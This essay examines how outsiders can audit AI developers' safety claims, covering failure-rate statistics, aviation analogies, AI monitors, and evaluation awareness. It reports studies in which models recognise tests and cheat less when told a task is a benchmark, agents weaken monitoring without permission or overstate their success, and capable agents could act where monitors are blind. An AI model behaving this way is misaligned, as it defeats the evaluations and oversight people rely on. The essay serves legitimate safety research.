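Some of a developer's claims are about process: a safeguard was running, staff carried out a test, or a warning reached the person who signed the approval. Each either happened or did not, and usually left a record, so an outsider can check it much as an inspector checks the paperwork in an aircraft factory. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters was a process failure that the company did not notice for eleven months, as a blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone could have found it by comparing a list of the platforms where people used the models with a list of those where the filters ran. Likewise, METR did not need a theory of alignment to notice that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

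Other claims predict what a model would do in situations that have not come up yet. Anthropic's judgement that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models is one such prediction, and nobody could confirm it from the company's records.

An outside check can settle some claims about a safeguard but not others. Developers use monitors, which are often AI models themselves, to watch the AI agents working inside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test whether monitors cover every place where the company uses agents, and whether they would detect an agent that had started operating outside the company's control. An evaluator can settle the question of coverage with an inventory. To test detection, the evaluator has to stage a rogue agent and hope that a real one would behave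 similarly.

Checks on process are still worth having. An outsider comparing documents could have found that Lawrence Mulloy's launch constraint never reached Level II, and that Boeing had not updated its certification plans after redesigning MCAS. But a model could still be misaligned even if its developer ran every safeguard and reported every warning.

### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

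The usual way to support a prediction is to test the model many times. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a million runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million conversations a day could fail up to 300 times a day. That might be acceptable for rude answers, but not for attacks on another company's servers.

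| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Runs or hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) explains that commercial aviation standards assess each function of an aircraft separately and set an acceptable failure rate according to how critical it is. A function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. No manufacturer could demonstrate that rate by logging flight hours, because 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to complete three billion hours.

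Manufacturers get round this by analysing components. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours, and any one of them can fly the aircraft. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Engineers can run a single computer on a bench for about 3,000 hours, or 125 days, to check that it meets the one-in-1,000 rate, then multiply the three rates to get the combined figure.

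Multiplying failure probabilities gives a reliable result only if the failures are independent. Cold stiffened both O-rings in a shuttle joint, so the second was a poor backup for the first. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, so there was no second probability to multiply by.

Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. An aviation standard called DO-178 requires developers to trace how they wrote and tested it from beginning to end. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because software developed and certified under the standard failed. That can be true only if "failed" means that the software departed from its specification, because the MCAS software followed Boeing's specification, which was wrong.

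There is much less to analyse in an AI model, because its developers train it as a whole. They have no list of parts with known failure rates and cannot trace a requirement to the part that meets it. They can apply this kind of analysis to the safeguards around the model. If a model attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses one attempt in 100, about one task in a million ends in undetected harm. But this again assumes that the two failures are independent. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that monitors often come from the same developer as the agents they watch. Such monitors may share the agents' blind spots, and a capable agent might act when the monitor was least likely to notice. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute says it reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems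 possible to monitor are weakening.

### Choosing an acceptable failure rate

Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure reflects a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has made that decision for alignment. Levy and Perl find that none of the main frameworks for regulating AI, including the EU's AI Act, sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In practice, the developer decides. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's risk assessments "a function of vibes". He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, without making clear what result would have crossed it. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but outsiders can hardly check them if nobody has stated what would have changed them.

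A regulator could set a standard without first solving alignment. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority choose the acceptable failure rate and the range of situations it applies to, and that engineers then estimate whether a system meets it. Their example is an automatic braking system, where it is fairly clear what counts as a failure. Their method is harder to apply to a chatbot. It relies on a statistical assumption that they acknowledge does not hold everywhere, and it leaves out deliberate attacks. People also disagree about whether a given answer is misaligned. But people would mostly agree that an agent should not switch off its own monitoring without permission, so a standard could begin with a few forbidden actions of that kind.

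### Volkswagen's software and models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* bound is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and a product can behave differently during a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to use their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on the road.

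If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it does not recognise are informative. For a model that recognises a share *s* of its tests, the bound becomes:

3 / (*n* × (1 − *s*))

If a model completes a million test runs without a failure but recognises 99% of them as tests, its failure rate in real use could be as high as three in 10,000. That is a hundred times the bound of three in a million that would apply if it recognised none of them. Evaluators seldom know what share of the tests a model recognises.

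Recent models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model scored highest. The study asked the models directly, so it measured roughly the most a model can recognise, and a model might have this ability and never use it.

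A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal workings of six open models and found a signal in each that helped to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model knew it was being evaluated, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show one. The signal was simple, and a better measure might have predicted more, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it noticed a test. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model spoke so often of being tested.

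The most important question is whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence on this is thinner. Anthropic examined internal signals in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

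*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards. In a task that tempted it to cheat, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. The sentence may also have changed how the model understood the task, by suggesting that a shortcut would count as cheating. But a developer that saw only the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheated without the sentence.

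The comparison with Volkswagen does not hold for intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detection on purpose, so people inside the company knew about it and investigators could look for it in the software. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know how much this changes the model's behaviour.

AI does have an equivalent of road testing, however. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. OpenAI also recorded in advance how often it expected GPT-5.4 to misbehave in each of 20 ways, a voluntary version of the registration that journals require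 for drug trials. Across several models, its typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger.

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 public conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That would still be accurate enough to expose a large increase in misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) says that ordinary tests cover too few situations and do not represent real use.

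Simulation can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million runs. Replaying past conversations also cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity that no earlier model had.

Researchers can also study how AI systems behave after release. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what, so a developer's figure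 for its own staff may be a poor guide to the rate among its customers. An AI model judged the sessions, using instructions that Transluce had refined to avoid false alarms. This kind of study is the closest to the West Virginia researchers' method, but it finds failures only after they have happened, which is too late for those that must not happen even once.

### Fast releases and few accidents

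An outside review may not cover a developer's newest models, because reviews take time and developers keep releasing models. On 5 November 2026, METR published its judgement on the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July, 16 weeks earlier. Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An airliner, by contrast, may fly for decades with much the same design.

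One answer is to assess a company over a period instead of each model, as METR did in its study of four developers, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Evaluators who stay inside a company can also follow its training methods and safeguards as they change. Another approach is to review only what is new in each model, as the FAA does when it amends a type certificate. The MAX showed the weakness of that approach, because a change that looks small on paper can matter a great deal. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about tests of biological risk, in which each model does slightly better than the last. He doubts that this method would give advance warning of the model that makes a real difference.

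AI also has few accidents to learn from. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They are right that nobody can derive such a probability from past catastrophes, but investigators can learn from near misses, such as the damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. AI developers had several near misses in 2026, and the AI Security Institute had an incident in its own testing.

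Near misses are useful warnings only if a disaster would have the same cause. Soot behind an O-ring and the loss of Challenger both came from a joint that failed to seal. It is much less clear that an agent that deletes a failing test has the same fault as one that would resist human control. If the causes differ, small incidents could become rarer while the risk of a large one grows.

### When the insiders do not know

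In the three older cases, someone inside the company had important evidence about whether the product was safe. Roger Boisjoly had seen the black soot, Merck's head of research had written that the heart events were real, and Boeing had a record of the ten-second reaction. An outsider with full access and enough time could have found each of these. An AI company may have no such document, because nobody there knows whether its model is aligned.

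Some evidence suggests that this situation is normal. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret the private evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned but expresses great worry about later ones. AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

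Outsiders can still show that a company does not know whether its model is aligned, and this is worth publishing when the company sounds more confident than its evidence allows. Jurkovic and colleagues did this when they called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Merck is a better precedent than it first appears, because even its head of research knew that the naproxen explanation was unproven. A new trial could have settled whether that explanation was true, which reading Merck's files could not have done.

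### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

Cotra argued in September 2026 that developers' claims are too vague to verify. She also pointed out that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests might mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is uncertain, because AI that improves AI could quickly make models far more capable.

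Cotra concludes that the greatest need is for much more evidence, and of better quality. She argues that developers should publish more of it, and that outside investigators should work as scientists do, forming hypotheses about risk, testing them in varied ways, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. She expects both companies and outside scientists to benefit. Rival companies seldom exchange detailed information in private, so they learn from one another's safety work mainly through publication. Scientists outside the industry could challenge its conclusions, and they have less to gain from moving fast.

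Cotra accepts that investigators have limited time and must leave out some confidential material. METR's report on the incident at Hugging Face, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Anthropic's redactions in November were a much harder test of her proposal, because they left outside scientists relying on METR's judgement, which she had hoped to avoid.

The best argument for auditing now is that many claims are already precise enough to check. There is a definite answer to whether a filter ran on a platform or whether a search covered every transcript, and developers have been wrong about such things. Auditors can also make vague claims more precise. For example, monika_j and Hobbhahn divide the general assurance that a company monitors its agents into six claims, each of which an evaluator could test. Companies are also already using and selling these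 models, so waiting for a mature science would leave today's safeguards unchecked.

Cotra calls this work valuable. The two sides mostly disagree about priorities, which matter because so few people can do either job. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests a way to serve both purposes. It recommends that companies concentrate on publishing the evidence about current risks and the biggest problems with their precautions, rather than on arguing that they are safe. Outside scientists could use such a report even if no claim in it was ready to verify. Auditors would still need to check that the company had not left out unfavourable evidence. With present methods, they could attest that the report is complete, but they could not honestly certify that a model is aligned.

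### The danger of a reassuring certificate

A weak check can be worse than none if people trust it too much. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request that preserved its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. The researchers concluded that approval based on such tests could "falsely certify unsafe systems". Gyges raises a political version of this worry, writing that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

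How little a weak test proves is easy to calculate. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and that a test detects 20% of those and never fails a safe model. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

Passing the test reduces the risk that the model is misaligned only from 10% to 8.2%. If the company then relaxes its safeguards, so that a misaligned model would do 25% more damage on average, the expected harm is slightly higher than before the test. A test that detected 90% of misaligned models would reduce the risk to about 1.1%, and the company would have to relax its safeguards much further to cancel out that benefit.

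These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for alignment tests, but they suggest that evaluators should publish what their tests could have missed. Jurkovic and colleagues did some of this when they wrote that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A fuller statement would give the model versions examined, the rarest failure the tests could have detected, and the share of tests the model recognised as tests. Such a statement would be less useful for advertising than a certificate, but it would give customers and regulators much less reason to relax their scrutiny.
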